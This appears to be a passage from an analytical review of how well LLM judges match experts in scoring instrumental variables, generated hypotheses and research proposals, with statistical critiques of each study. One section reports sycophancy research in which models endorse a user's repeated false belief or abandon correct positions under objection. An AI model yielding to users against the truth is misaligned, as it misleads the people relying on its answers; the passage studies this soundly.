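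That instrument is valid only if the next-younger sibling has no influence beyond changing the overall mix, which a reader might well doubt. The benchmark takes this exclusion assumption as given, so a model whose answer rejected the instrument on those grounds would lose the mark. The questions also come from published work, so many of them may be in a model's training data.

Exclusion is a claim about counterfactuals, or circumstances that never arose. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses open-ended scenarios to test counterfactual reasoning in general. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second but were far from perfect. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often govern the consequences, whereas most disputed instruments concern people and institutions.

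None of these tests measures whether a model can judge exclusion for an instrument that is new to it, and settled cases can hardly test this. Sarsons's critique appeared in 2015, eleven years after researchers first used rain to study conflict. By the time researchers accept or reject an instrument, the objections to it are in the training data of the next generation of models. To test a model on new instruments, a researcher needs verdicts that are not yet in print, and the obvious way to get them is to ask economists.

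## Agreement with economists on newly proposed instruments

Han asked a panel of economists to score newly proposed instruments, and the October 2026 version of *Mining Causality* uses their scores to build and test an LLM judge. The economists gave these scores for this study, so the scores are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but they are still opinions.

### A search that never mentions instruments

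When Han asked GPT-4 directly for instruments, it mostly returned ones from well-known articles, so the search prompts avoid the word "instrument". The model plays the person whose decision is the treatment, such as a high school graduate deciding whether to go to college. The first prompt asks for forty factors that could influence this decision but affect later earnings only through it, which expresses relevance and exclusion in everyday words. The second prompt covers independence by giving the student a family background and asking which factors are unrelated to ability, personality and school quality.

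Han ran the prompts in six domains: the returns to attending college, the returns to years of education, demand at a fish market, production in manufacturing firms, peer influence on farmers' use of new technology, and peer influence on teenage smoking. GPT-4's final list had 70 candidate instruments. Some were familiar, such as distance to college, and others looked new, such as campus crime rates.

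### What nine economists thought of the candidates

Nine economists each scored all 70 candidates from 1 to 5 on validity and on how likely the instrument was to exist in the literature already. Han calls the second score non-novelty, and a 5 means most familiar. Han grouped the validity scores by the non-novelty scores that went with them and used the average validity score of the most familiar group as a benchmark.

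| Domain | Average validity, most novel | Average validity, most familiar (benchmark) | Novel candidates at or above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| College attendance | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3 |
| Years of education | 3.00 | 3.19 | 2 |
| Fish market | 1.92 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Production | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1 |
| Farmers' technology | 2.36 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Teenage smoking | 2.10 | 2.00 | 10 |

Even the established instruments averaged below 3 in two domains. The low average is unsurprising for college attendance, because the established instruments there include parents' education, which probably affects a person's earnings in several ways besides college.

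Han counts 21 candidates as both novel and at least as valid as the benchmark, but the rule for inclusion is loose. A candidate qualifies if the economists who gave it the same low familiarity score (1 or 2) rated its validity highly enough on average. The other economists' ratings of it do not count. Suppose eight economists call fuel costs a familiar instrument with a validity of 2, and one calls them new with a validity of 4. Fuel costs would then be listed with a score of 4. The list does include fuel costs for the fish market with that score, although supply-side costs are a standard type of instrument for prices. Some of the 21 entries may therefore rest on one economist's opinion.

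Ten of the 21 come from the smoking domain, where a score of 2 out of 5 was enough. One of them is a school's smoking policy, which is meant to capture the influence of a teenager's peers. If the peers attend the same school as the teenager, the policy also affects the teenager directly, so the exclusion restriction fails.

### Turning the survey into a judge

Han wanted to compare search strategies on thousands of candidates, far more than a panel could score, and so built a judge to predict the panel's scores.

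Some economists are more lenient than others, and Han first removes this difference with an ordered-logit model, a standard model for ratings on a scale. The probability that expert j gives instrument i the score s is

Λ(κₛ − θᵢ − bⱼ) − Λ(κₛ₋₁ − θᵢ − bⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the instrument's underlying quality as the experts see it, bⱼ is the expert's leniency, the κ's are cutoffs between adjacent scores, and Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Quality is the sum of a domain effect and a deviation for the individual instrument. With made-up cutoffs of −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, an instrument with θ = 0 gets an average score of 2.55 from a typical expert (b = 0) and 3.15 from a lenient one (b = 1). Han uses the typical expert's average as the target for the judge. The estimation also pulls an instrument with few or inconsistent scores toward the mean of its domain. At this stage Han adds two economists whom the survey results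 leave out because their validity scores were incomplete.

Han then prompts GPT-5 to act as an academic economist. The prompt defines a valid instrument, describes the domain and lists all but one of the domain's instruments with their adjusted expert scores, rounded to whole numbers. GPT-5 scores the remaining instrument for validity and non-novelty, and Han repeats this for each of the 70 instruments.

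GPT-5's raw scores spread more widely than the experts' averages, so Han's last step is to calibrate them to the experts' scale with a function that preserves their order. For validity, raw scores of 1 to 5 become 1.95, 2.34, 2.73, 3.11 and 3.50.

### What the judge's accuracy means for one instrument

The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the adjusted expert scores was 0.64 for validity and 0.78 for non-novelty. If we treat the 70 instruments as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for validity runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.77. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between domains, since the judge's examples show whether the economists were generous or harsh in each domain.

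Han therefore compares the judge with a naive predictor that gives every instrument the average score of its domain. For validity, the judge's mean absolute error was 0.27 points, 18 percent lower than the naive predictor's 0.33. For non-novelty, it was 0.30 points, 32 percent lower than the naive predictor's 0.44.

Validity rises by an average of 0.06 points per instrument, about a sixth of the distance between two adjacent calibrated scores. Suppose a researcher wants instruments that a typical expert would score at 3 or more. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, a mean absolute error of 0.27 implies a standard deviation of about 0.34. An instrument with a calibrated score of 3.11 then has a 37 percent chance of an expert score below 3. The researcher would reject an instrument with a calibrated score of 2.73, but it has a 21 percent chance of an expert score above 3.

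An individual economist's rating would be harder to predict than this average. In the made-up example above, the typical expert's average rating is 2.55, but such an expert would have an 18 percent chance of giving the instrument a 1 and an equal chance of giving it a 4 or 5.

Calibration also keeps every score between 1.95 and 3.50. This is reasonable for a forecast, which should stay near the average when the evidence is weak. But a researcher who required a score of 4 would reject every instrument, and the judge cannot identify instruments that the economists would consider almost certainly invalid.

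### Scoring 6,000 candidates

Han used the judge to compare five strategies for prompting GPT-4o to propose instruments. Two use role-play, one in a single step and the other in two. In the other three, Han defined what an instrument is and asked for examples directly, in one case also asking for instruments that nobody had used before. Each strategy ran ten times in each of the six domains and produced twenty candidates per run, for a total of 6,000 across all strategies. GPT-5 rewrote every candidate in a standard format to hide from the judge which strategy had produced it.

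| Strategy | Average validity | Novel | Established | Novel groups at or above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, two steps | 2.54 | 34% | 23% | 60 |
| Role-play, one step | 2.56 | 31% | 21% | 26 |
| Direct, two steps | 2.74 | 18% | 44% | 2 |
| Direct, one step | 2.77 | 7% | 51% | 0 |
| Direct, asked for novelty | 2.80 | 9% | 41% | 4 |

The last column counts groups of candidates with nearly the same meaning. Han concludes that role-play produces many more instruments that are both novel and likely valid, while direct prompts tend to return established ones.

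The novelty half of this conclusion is fairly convincing, because the judge is better at predicting familiarity and the differences are large. The figure of 60 is less impressive, because each strategy's benchmark is the average validity of its own established candidates. For role-play, this was only about 2.3 in the two domains that supply 50 of the 60 groups. Han notes that many of these groups are therefore of modest validity. In the appendix's lists, 35 of the 60 groups average 2.34, the calibrated value of a raw 2 out of 5, and none averages more than a raw 3. The groups for the effect of years of education include annual field trips and mental health support at school. Mental health support could raise a student's later earnings without keeping the student in school longer, which would violate exclusion.

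Han also applies a fixed standard, the share of runs that contain at least one novel candidate with a raw validity score of 3 or more. Two-step role-play met it in 75 percent of runs, one-step role-play in 60 percent and the direct strategies in 27 to 42 percent. Role-play seems to do better because it produces more novel candidates, which gives it more chances to meet the standard, rather than better ones. Two-step role-play yields about seven per run, and the direct strategies yield between one and four. If a novel candidate from any strategy had an 18 percent chance of scoring 3 or more, a run with seven would contain at least one such candidate 75 percent of the time, and a run with two would do so 33 percent of the time. These figures are close to Han's, and Han also finds that the average validity of novel candidates is about the same for every strategy.

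The judge may also be less accurate on the 6,000 instruments than on the 70 in the test. The 70 all came from two-step role-play, and the judge received the same short explanations as the economists. For the 6,000, it received rewritten versions in which GPT-5 argues that each instrument meets the relevance, exclusion and independence conditions. Han does not report checking any of these scores against economists' judgments.

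### Validity or familiarity?

Validity tends to rise with familiarity in both the economists' scores and the judge's. The clearest case is production, where the economists' average validity score rises steadily from 1.92 for the most novel candidates to 3.72 for the most familiar. Perhaps researchers have already found the best instruments, and referees have rejected many of the bad ones. Or perhaps economists trust an instrument more because they have seen it in print.

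The judge's examples show the validity and non-novelty scores side by side, and it gives both in a single reply. It could correlate positively with the economists on validity just by recognizing established instruments and scoring them higher, without evaluating exclusion. Comparing the judge with a predictor that uses only the non-novelty scores would show how much of the 0.64 comes from this shortcut, but Han compares it only with the domain average. If the share is large, the judge will be least reliable on new instruments.

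Familiarity can even count against an instrument. In *Broken Instruments*, Gallen and Raymond (2021) assembled a dataset of about 960 papers that use instruments and argue that repeated use can "collectively invalidate" instruments, partly for the same reason Mellon objects to rain. They add that a variable's past value is a risky instrument if the variable affects many outcomes that persist over time, because the past value can still affect the present through those outcomes.

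### How far economists disagree

The average of nine opinions is a more meaningful target if the nine roughly agree, but Han does not report how closely they agreed. A much larger survey shows how divided economists can be about a single instrument. In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 352 experts about the death rates of early European settlers, which Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used in 2001 as an instrument for the quality of a country's institutions. David Albouy published a critique in 2012, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied. Most respondents had cited one of these three papers.

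After reading neutral summaries of the exchange, 51 percent of respondents sided more with Albouy, 38 percent sided more with the original authors, and 11 percent were neutral. The answers were spread across the whole scale. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that institutions matter for development, but not that settler deaths had shaped them in the way the instrument requires. A small panel could easily misrepresent a population this divided. If we drew nine experts from it at random, more of them would side with the original authors than with Albouy about 28 percent of the time.

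The survey is not direct evidence about exclusion, because Albouy mainly criticized the data. For 36 of the 64 countries, the original paper used death rates from other countries. When Albouy dropped these countries and made other changes, the link between settler deaths and institutions was no longer statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. The dispute is therefore largely about relevance, which can be tested with data. Buchner and colleagues attribute the lasting disagreement to the lack of an independent standard for choosing between the two ways of constructing the data. Economists have even less evidence for settling disagreements about exclusion. Only about 10 percent of the experts invited individually took part, and critics of the original paper may have been more likely to respond, so the exact split is uncertain.

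### Han's reply

Han acknowledges that valid instruments have no ground truth, only more and less compelling narratives. Han therefore offers the lists as a starting point that can suggest variables and settings to consider, and leaves the final choice to a human researcher, writing that AI "cannot be the ultimate authority (at least not yet)".

This is a good defense of the search, because a researcher needs only one valid instrument and can easily discard the rest. It is a weaker defense of the judge, which determines which of several thousand candidates the researcher looks at. Han advises researchers to look for candidates that the judge scores as both novel and valid. Han also used the judge's scores to pick 47 groups of candidates and had GPT-5 search the web for suitable datasets, which it found for 30 of the groups. A researcher may therefore never see an instrument that the judge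 wrongly scores low, and may be given a dataset ready for analysis with one that it wrongly scores high.

### A second model that argues against each instrument

Han suggests having a second model criticize the candidates before anyone scores them. This adversary is told that the variables are candidate instruments and gives reasons why each may be invalid. The first model, the defender, then revises its list in response to the objections. In *IV Co-Scientist*, the critics themselves accept or reject each instrument.

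The adversary raised some good objections. For the fish market, GPT-4 had proposed weather as an instrument for price because storms reduce the catch. The adversary pointed out that bad weather also keeps customers at home, and the defender replaced weather with global climate patterns such as El Niño. Han finds the new lists more sophisticated but notes that many of the new variables are weak instruments.

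Replacing local weather with El Niño may not remove the problem. Suppose local weather affects price by π = 0.2 and directly affects demand by γ = 0.05, so its bias γ/π is 0.25. If El Niño acts only through local weather and changes it a tenth as much, then El Niño has π = 0.02 and γ = 0.005, and the bias is still 0.25. The bias would be smaller only if El Niño also affected the catch in some way that did not involve the weather customers see. But El Niño's direct effect on demand is harder to notice, so a judge might well prefer it as an instrument.

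Han warns that the defender may reject all its earlier choices unless the prompt tells it to provide a list. An adversary told to argue against every variable will object to sound instruments as well as bad ones, so the defender has to weigh the strength of each objection. Requiring a list prevents a blanket rejection, but it also means that some instruments will survive even if none is valid. Han's economists scored the candidates from before this step, so there is no measure of whether the step improves them.

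Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give in to users, suggests that defenders may be poor at weighing objections. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then showed each model a different answer from another model. The models were more likely to adopt the other answer when it came as a user's follow-up than when they had to choose between both answers shown together. Detailed reasoning made a challenge more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Han's defender is in much the same position, since it receives reasoned objections after giving its answer.

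Newer models also give in. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who keeps repeating a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed the false belief within 5 turns in 25 percent of conversations and within 25 turns in 65 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51 and 97 percent. These figures include a few cases in which the model did not know the correct answer to begin with. Han's defender faces only one round of objections, many of which are right, so the rates do not apply directly to it. But Tang and colleagues also found that the written reasoning of models that gave in, where available, often still contained the correct position. A defender could likewise drop an instrument that its own reasoning supports.

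A researcher could avoid some of this by giving a fresh model the original argument and the objection together, since Kim and Khashabi found that models were less easily swayed when they compared both sides at once.

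## Agreement with scientists on generated hypotheses

Han's panel had nine economists, but other researchers have collected thousands of expert opinions on a related task, judging scientific hypotheses and research proposals written by language models. Experiments could eventually settle many of these hypotheses, unlike an exclusion restriction, but anyone rating one today works in much the same way, from a short description and background knowledge. Four studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with experts on such material. The two larger studies concluded that LLM judges are poor substitutes for scientists, and the two smaller ones concluded that they are about as good as an individual expert.

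### Scientists rating hypotheses for their own papers

The largest study is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It began with 121,640 preprints from after 2023 in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each paper, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the research question, factual background and the authors' hypotheses. In one example, the question is why borrowers repay group loans more reliably than individual ones, and the hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another. Bao and colleagues discarded any background that revealed the authors' hypotheses, then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from only the question and the remaining background.

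They invited 112,101 authors and asked each to rate five of the model-written hypotheses for their own paper, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test it), probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. Only about 6 percent of those invited, 6,749 scientists, took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Participants resembled the others invited in career length, productivity, citations and past use of AI.

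Bao and colleagues gave the same definitions and scale to three LLM judges: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' ratings at more than 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or probability. At 0.35, a judge's scores account for about 12 percent of the variation in the ratings (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Showing a judge the scientist's own hypotheses, so that it could adopt that person's viewpoint, usually improved agreement a little.

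It is hard to say how bad a correlation of 0.35 is, because usually only one scientist rated each hypothesis. Scientists differ in taste and generosity, which limits how well anyone can predict a single rating. If two scientists' ratings correlate at ρ, a judge that matched the field's average opinion exactly would correlate at only √ρ with one scientist's ratings. That limit is 0.55 if ρ is 0.3, and 0.75 if ρ is 0.56. The judges fall short of both limits, but by much less if scientists mostly disagree with each other.

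All three judges also bunched their scores in the upper middle of the scale and rarely gave the extreme scores that scientists often used. Bao and colleagues told the judges to give a 1 or a 9 when a hypothesis was clearly poor or excellent, but this raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points. Calibration can spread out bunched scores, but it cannot separate two hypotheses that received the same score.

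Such ties matter when a researcher uses the scores to choose between hypotheses. Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis above the other, and checked whether the judges' scores gave the same order. For novelty, Gemini's scores matched the scientist's order in only 30 percent of pairs. Pairs with equal scores seem to count as misses, so a judge that gave equal scores in 40 percent of pairs and guessed the rest would also get 30 percent. When Bao and colleagues asked the judges directly which hypothesis was better, accuracy rose to between 53 and 61 percent, but the answers changed when they swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

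### A judge trained on the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge. It is a reward model, a language model that outputs a number instead of text, and they built it from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B. If r(a) and r(b) are its scores for two hypotheses, the probability that a scientist rates a above b is modeled as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A lead of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a probability of 69 percent. Training pushes the score of the hypothesis the scientist rated higher above the other's score, and can require a wider gap when the ratings were further apart.

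On pairs the model had not seen in training, the biology version agreed with the scientist 69 percent of the time on novelty, 67 percent on probability and 62 percent on feasibility. The social science version scored 64, 67 and 62 percent. Three leading general-purpose reward models scored between 47 and 55 percent.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one set of reviewers scored one paper above another, a different set gave the same order 61 percent of the time. The trained model does better in biology, but the two tasks are not equally hard. The scores for two papers usually come from different people, one of whom may be harsher, whereas the model predicts how one person orders hypotheses on one question. Two scientists comparing the same pair of hypotheses might well agree more than 61 percent of the time. Bao and colleagues therefore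 call 61 percent a minimum that any reliable model should exceed.

### Ideation Arena

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons instead of ratings. They had 24 AI systems write research proposals in computer science. Fourteen were plain language models and ten were research agents (five designs, each run with two underlying models). Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper and had to propose a new method without looking anything else up. Then 105 researchers compared pairs of proposals without knowing which systems had written them. They could prefer either proposal, declare a tie or call both bad. For overall quality, the question was which idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

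Chen and colleagues tested 14 LLM judges on the resulting comparisons, which number over 6,000. They report soft accuracy, the percentage agreement with experts with partial credit for ties. They say only that ties count as half, but the following rule reproduces their figures for random guessing. A judge earns one point for matching the expert's verdict, half a point if only one of the two calls a tie, and nothing for picking the opposite proposal. For example, if an expert's verdicts on four pairs are A, A, tie and B, and the judge's are A, B, A and B, the judge earns 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points out of 4, or 62.5 percent.

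| Criterion | Random guessing | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 51.1% | 58.8% | 69.3% |

Most of the 14 judges scored in the low to mid 60s on overall quality, but only three passed 60 percent on feasibility, their worst criterion. Feasibility is also the criterion most like judging an untestable assumption, because the experts had to mark down proposals that relied on nonexistent datasets or impossible mechanisms.

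Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 72.6 percent, but its lead is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues reran 11 of the judges on 500 comparisons, some scores moved by several points. Kimi K2, for example, rose from 65 to 70 percent. They could not retest Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was no longer available.

Whether 72.6 percent is good depends on how often experts agree with one another, and Chen and colleagues give two figures for this that are hard to reconcile: an agreement of 56.8 percent on overall quality and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. Alpha corrects for chance agreement. With this mix of verdicts, 0.61 would mean a soft accuracy of roughly 80 percent between two experts.

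The figure of 56.8 percent cannot be the experts' soft accuracy on the whole dataset, because the best judge, Gemini, could not then have reached 72.6 percent. If experts split 68 to 32 on every pair, two random experts would agree 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 56 percent of the time, and a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random expert 68 percent of the time. No judge could do noticeably better than that when experts agree so rarely. Perhaps the 56.8 percent counts only identical verdicts, or perhaps the pairs that several experts saw were harder than the rest. Until someone resolves this, we cannot tell whether the judges did better or worse than another expert would have.

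### Two studies in which the judge matched the experts

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a system that searches for research ideas that make sense but that current researchers are unlikely to think of. Evaluating it took thousands of comparisons, more than they could ask of experts, so they used GPT-5.5 as a judge. To check the judge, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one of ten pairs of research reports, with five people assigned to each pair. The judge agreed with 68 percent of the 50 verdicts, while the experts agreed with one another 58 percent of the time. The judge matched the majority verdict on 8 of the 10 pairs.

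A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. When experts agree with each other 58 percent of the time, the highest score a judge can be expected to reach is about 70 percent, so the judge's 68 percent is close to the maximum. But with only ten pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54 to 80 percent, which includes the experts' 58 percent.

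The reports also showed how each idea had turned out, because an automated pipeline had refined it, run small experiments and written up the results. Artiles and colleagues then used a GPT-5.5 judge in a tournament of untried ideas. Their system won 55.6 percent of its matches, against 48.9 percent for ideas from Claude. The two systems had tied on overall quality when ten people rated ideas from each. These results do not contradict each other, because the judge was assessing coherent originality rather than overall quality. Still, a check on finished reports does little to show that the judge can assess untried ideas.

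In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to write research proposals and used a language model to score them. Two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. Scores from the best three of the five LLM judges correlated with the experts' average score at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

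This comparison favors the judges, because the average of two ratings contains less noise than one rating. If a third expert's scores correlated with each of the other two at 0.56, their correlation with the average would be

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The judges therefore did slightly worse than another expert of the same kind would be expected to, but the study is too small to be sure. With 50 proposals, the 95 percent confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.33 to 0.73.

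### Why the findings differ

| Study | What the experts judged | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 25,139 short hypotheses | r of 0.35 at most | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Over 6,000 pairs of proposals | 59.5–72.6% | 56.8%, or alpha of 0.61 |
| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of reports | 68% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 proposals | r of 0.51–0.59 | r of 0.56 |

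Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret similar scores. A score of 68 percent would have put GPT-5.5 near the top in Ideation Arena, where Chen and colleagues consider even 72.6 percent unreliable. Artiles and colleagues see 68 percent as a success because their experts agreed with one another less. Their confidence interval contains the overall quality scores of all 14 judges in Ideation Arena, so ten pairs were too few to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

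Mixing strong and weak systems makes a judge look better. In Ideation Arena, the ratings Chen and colleagues computed for the 24 systems run from 675 to 1,294. On the usual chess-derived scale, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, so the top system would beat the bottom one about 97 percent of the time. The weakest systems wrote proposals that were short, generic or incomplete, which a judge can notice without following the science. If all systems met equally often, a judge that ignored the ideas and always picked the higher-rated system would have a soft accuracy of about 72 percent, almost the same as Gemini's. The mix of nine systems in IdeaScientist may have helped its judges in the same way. Bao and colleagues also used models of very different strength, but their hypotheses were only a few sentences long and so showed fewer surface signs of a weak model.

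Ranking systems is also easier than judging single ideas, because errors average out. Suppose a judge picks the better system's proposal in 60 percent of comparisons. After 100 independent comparisons, the probability that the better system is ahead is about 97 percent. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues could drop half of their experts at random and get almost the same ranking of systems, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. A developer comparing two systems can therefore use a fairly poor judge, provided that its errors do not favor one of them, but averaging does not help a researcher who has one hypothesis to accept or reject.

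The models that Bao and colleagues tested, which date from 2025, are also older than GPT-5.5 and the judges in IdeaScientist. Improvements in the models may explain part of the difference, but no one has tested the newer judges against the 25,139 ratings.

Finally, each group of researchers had a stake in how well the judges did. Artiles and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had built systems that generate ideas, and much of their evidence that these systems work comes from an LLM judge, so that evidence would have been weak if the judge had failed its check. Chen and colleagues, who offer a benchmark for improving judges, and Bao and colleagues, who offer a trained replacement, instead had an incentive to find fault with existing judges. These incentives are no reason to dismiss the results, but a test by researchers with no judge or generator of their own would be more convincing.

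### What the experts reward

The scientists' ratings are a questionable standard because they varied with how closely a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own. Bao and colleagues measured the similarity between each model-written hypothesis and the scientist's, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, the scientist's rating was about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Willingness to adopt the hypothesis was also 0.13 points higher, even after the researchers accounted for those three ratings.

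Not all of this is bias, because the scientists had already studied the question. If their own hypothesis had held up, a similar one probably is more likely to be true, and it is also less new to them. But their knowledge of the results less easily explains why they were more willing to adopt a familiar hypothesis than an unfamiliar one they had rated just as highly. They may have preferred work that suited their skills and equipment, which is sensible but is not evidence for the hypothesis. Scientists also cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than about whether it was new. An extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt it by 0.31 points, and an extra point for novelty raised it by 0.12.

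A judge trained on such ratings can learn these preferences. Bao and colleagues' reward model receives the scientist's own hypotheses as part of its input, so it could score well on probability by picking the candidate closer to them, and on novelty by picking the one further away. A simple baseline that uses only this similarity could test for this, but Bao and colleagues do not include one. There is a similar doubt about Han's judge, concerning familiar instruments.

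Experts respond to presentation as well. In Ideation Arena, when two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8 to 58.7 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. A longer proposal may contain more thought, so this preference too is only partly a bias.

The preference for familiar ideas is a problem for projects like that of Artiles and colleagues, who want ideas that researchers would not think of. They validated their judge by its agreement with a majority of experts. A judge that passes this test may recognize ideas that experts already find convincing but miss sound ideas that they would overlook. None of these agreement figures shows whether the preferred ideas succeed when someone tries them.

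The hypotheses that scientists rated also differ from exclusion restrictions in that few of them claim an effect is absent. All 26 models proposed such hypotheses less often than the scientists had in their own papers. Even perfect agreement on these ratings would therefore reveal little about how a judge handles claims of no effect, which Lee and colleagues found models seldom predict correctly.

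### Ranking hypotheses by the model's own probabilities

All these judges give their verdict in response to a prompt or after training on ratings. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, suggest measuring how predictable a language model finds the hypothesis instead. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Rajwal and colleagues give it a paper's background and research question, followed by a candidate hypothesis, and record the probability it assigned to each token of the hypothesis. The score is the average surprise:

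S = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | everything before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, and another has four with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Their scores are 1.15 and 1.73, so the method ranks the first higher. Rajwal and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities.

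They tested both on 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, the model had to pick the real hypothesis from a list that also contained 15 incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 6 percent of the time. They used seven open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. They also used GPT-5 as a prompted judge, asking it to name the five most plausible hypotheses on each list, in order.

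| Method | Real hypothesis ranked first |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, average of seven models | 33.1% |
| Raw numbers, average of seven models | 32.8% |
| Raw numbers, best model (Llama 3.2 1B) | 53.1% |
| Raw numbers, worst model (Gemma 2 2B) | 13.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% |

The 53.1 percent is the best result from 14 combinations of model and method, and Rajwal and colleagues warn that they picked it after seeing the results. The probability score is more consistent, with every model between 28 and 37 percent, still well above GPT-5's result.

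One of the comparisons understates GPT-5's performance. Rajwal and colleagues report that it ranked the real hypothesis above an incorrect one in only 37.4 percent of pairings, which is below chance. But they scored GPT-5 as ranking the real hypothesis last whenever it fell outside the top five, which happened for 58.3 percent of papers. In those cases GPT-5 had ranked five incorrect hypotheses above the real one and left it tied with the other ten. Counting each of those ties as half a win raises the figure to about 57 percent, which is above chance but still below the 69 to 74 percent that the open models achieved with the probability score.

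The prompt may also have hurt GPT-5's performance, because the model had to rank all 16 hypotheses and then give only the top five, with no room to write out its reasoning. Rajwal and colleagues tested one proprietary model with one prompt, so their result does not show that probabilities beat prompted verdicts in general.

It is also unclear what the probabilities measure. Memory of the papers is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the papers date from 2024 or later and the best results came from two Llama models whose training data end in December 2023. Style is a likelier explanation, because experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may simply read better than the incorrect ones. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate good writing from plausibility. The ranking of the models also points to style. Larger models would be expected to do better if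 the results depended mostly on scientific knowledge, but the model with 20 billion parameters did worst on the probability score, and the smallest did best with the raw numbers. A fairer test would first have the same writer or language model rewrite all 16 hypotheses in one style.

Bao and colleagues tried almost the same quantity, averaged over four open models, as a measure of novelty. The four models largely agreed on which hypotheses were surprising, but their surprise scores had almost no correlation with the scientists' novelty ratings. Bao and colleagues did not test plausibility in this way, so the scores could still be linked to it.

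The method would probably favor conventional claims if it were applied to exclusion. Researchers who publish a study based on an instrument nearly always write that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. A language model trained on such papers may predict that sentence very easily whether or not it is true.

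## Tests with flaws planted in studies

Researchers can also create cases with a known right answer by inserting or deleting one thing in the description of a sound study, then checking whether an LLM judge notices. Suppose a paper reports that emissions in two provinces moved together for years before one of them introduced a carbon price. If a researcher rewrites this passage to say that emissions were already diverging, the paper's case for parallel trends now has a flaw, and the researcher can mark the judge's answer without knowing how the carbon price affected emissions. The test therefore shows whether the judge can tell if a paper reports adequate evidence for an assumption, not whether it can tell if the assumption is true.

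### How ARGUS audits a study

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built a system called ARGUS for audits of this kind. It covers difference-in-differences studies, which subtract the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. If emissions fall by 10 percent in the province with a carbon price and by 4 percent in the other, the estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. ARGUS checks eleven dimensions of such a study, and for each one Zhang and colleagues planted a flaw that the methods literature warns about:

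| Dimension | Planted flaw |
|---|---|
| Parallel trends | Groups diverge before the policy |
| No anticipation | Outcomes change before the policy starts |
| Staggered timing | Already treated regions serve as controls |
| Spillovers | The policy may affect the untreated group |
| Control group | The untreated group is not comparable |
| Specification | The analysis adjusts for an unsuitable variable |
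| Inference | Standard errors are too small |
| Sample period | Researchers picked a convenient window |
| Concurrent policies | Another policy may explain the result |
| Placebo and robustness | These checks are missing |
| Data measurement | The way of measuring changes partway |

For each dimension, ARGUS first searches the paper for a fixed list of terms, such as "event study" for parallel trends, and keeps the four sections or captions that contain them most often. A language model then labels each passage as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If any passage is relevant, a second model call assesses whether the evidence is adequate. The verdict is low risk if the evidence is sufficient, medium if it is partial, and high if it is missing or flawed. If no passage is relevant, ARGUS abstains and outputs "unknown". A full audit takes up to 22 model calls.

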